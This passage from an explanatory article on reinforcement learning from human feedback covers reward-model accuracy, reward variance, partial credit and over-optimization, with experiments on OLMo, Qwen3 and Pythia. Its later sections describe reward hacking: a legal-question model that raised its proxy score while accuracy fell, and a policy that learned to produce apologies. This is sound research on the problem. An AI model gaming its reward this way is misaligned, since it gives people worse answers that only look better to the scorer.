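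Shang and colleagues report similar patterns with another data set, with another stand-in for the true reward, and with a GPT model as the judge. Accuracy predicted the results much less well when they measured it on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts.

One of the 13 reward models ranked 83% of the comparisons correctly, a higher share than seven of the others. Training OLMo on it produced the largest gain of all 13. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on it, the GPT judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's less than 1% of the time. No measure that ignores the policy can predict both outcomes. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict both either, since it was 85% in each case.

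### Partial credit

Middling responses also occur in tasks where a program can check the answer. If a task has two requirements, a developer can give half a point for each, or one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. Under the half-point scheme, a response that meets only one requirement becomes a middling response, and training can shift the policy toward it.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with the same two formatting rules. In one experiment, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model initially followed one rule far more often than the other. It learned only this easier rule when it got partial credit for following just one, but could learn both when it got credit only for following both.

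That second result held in only about half of the runs. In the rest, rewarding only full success taught the model neither rule, because the model has to produce a fully correct response by chance before it gets any reward. Both schemes tended to work well when the model followed both rules about equally often at the start. For some other pairs, with very different starting rates, the model learned both rules only with partial credit. Shang and colleagues therefore don't recommend one scheme for every task. They cite work by Sun and colleagues that gives partial credit first and later rewards only full correctness, which helps when the starting model almost never succeeds.

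### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the current policy. If all the common responses have nearly the same score, r(y) − V is close to zero for each, and the logits barely change.

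The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound by a factor of 10. The result covers any language model that picks its next word through a softmax, including neural networks, and it applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

Ranking accuracy places no limit on how small the variance can be. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. There is also one that is wrong about almost every pair and trains quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. (With N possible responses, that one response appears in a share 2/N of all pairs, and the reward model can be wrong about all the others.)

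Multiplying all scores by a large number raises their variance, but this didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. In practice, the policy learns from a sample of responses, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, with all scores on the same scale.

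| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to own responses only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked responses perfectly but raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, a learned reward model raised it faster than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation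 with accuracy was negative partly because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance.

High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models. One had the highest variance on every language model and produced the largest gains in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

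In the three-response example, training on the true rewards is slow because the reward variance collapses during training, to about 0.005 when the policy produces almost nothing but the middling response. The variance at the start doesn't explain the delay. It is 0.82 under the true rewards and only 0.19 under the helpful wrong score, yet training on the true rewards is about 45 times slower.

Other methods don't need variance in the same way. If a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. Natural policy gradient would also help in theory, but Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every model parameter.

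### Errors that become harmful later

These results mostly describe the early part of training. A wrong score for a rare response is harmless while the response stays rare, but if the score is high, training makes the response more common. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three responses:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
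|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw pairs of different responses from the starting policy, the proxy ranks 92% of them correctly. Its only mistakes involve the rare response. With the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ, we can work out what happens as the penalty weakens:

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of the rare response | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
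|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.0025 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.404 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first, because the proxy correctly scores the good response above the fair one, but then falls far below its starting value. A measure that weights errors by the starting probabilities gives almost no weight to the one error that determines the final result.

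This pattern is called *over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and fitting smaller ones to its preferences. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but the gold score often improves at first and then starts to fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports similar declines for methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

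The decline can begin very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still only about 0.007, so a typical KL penalty would have had little effect. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

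An error can also affect a whole style of response rather than just a few responses. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to produce apologies and kept doing so until training collapsed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem as one of coverage, in which the reward model has to extrapolate when a policy finds styles or formats that were rare in the comparisons.

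Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses and refitting the reward model helps correct its overestimates, much as a bandit agent corrects an overestimate by playing the arm. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this approach with a gold reward model. Over-optimization shrank over successive rounds, but the improvements levelled off after about three, and some over-optimization remained.

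*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among sampled responses, in which true reward can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which responses the errors favour. A delay in reaching the highest proxy score can even protect the policy. In Gans's example, policy gradient with orthonormal features would first settle on the good response, whose proxy score is only slightly below the highest. If the developer stopped training there, the rare response would never take over.

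### Where neural networks depart from the theory

The classification of errors assumes that each response has a fixed feature vector, but a neural network's features change as it learns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the network's internal representations of the same responses differed significantly between training steps. Two responses that hardly influence each other at the start may therefore influence each other more later, and an error that was helpful at first could become harmful.

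The theory also covers only one prompt at a time, while a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. A response can therefore become more likely because of the scores similar responses received on other prompts, even if the policy never generates it for this prompt. This weakens the argument about rare responses, which requires every response with a wrong score to be rare.

Exact gradients are another idealization, since training estimates them from sampled responses. In the experiments with 13 reward models, the policy wrote four responses per prompt and went through the prompts twice, for about 78,000 responses. A loophole that appears once in a million responses has about an 8% chance of appearing in such a run. It would have a tiny effect in every run with exact gradients, but with samples it usually has none. If it does appear and gets a high score, the update makes it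 more likely to appear again. Two runs with the same reward model can therefore end differently, as they did when only fully correct responses earned a reward.
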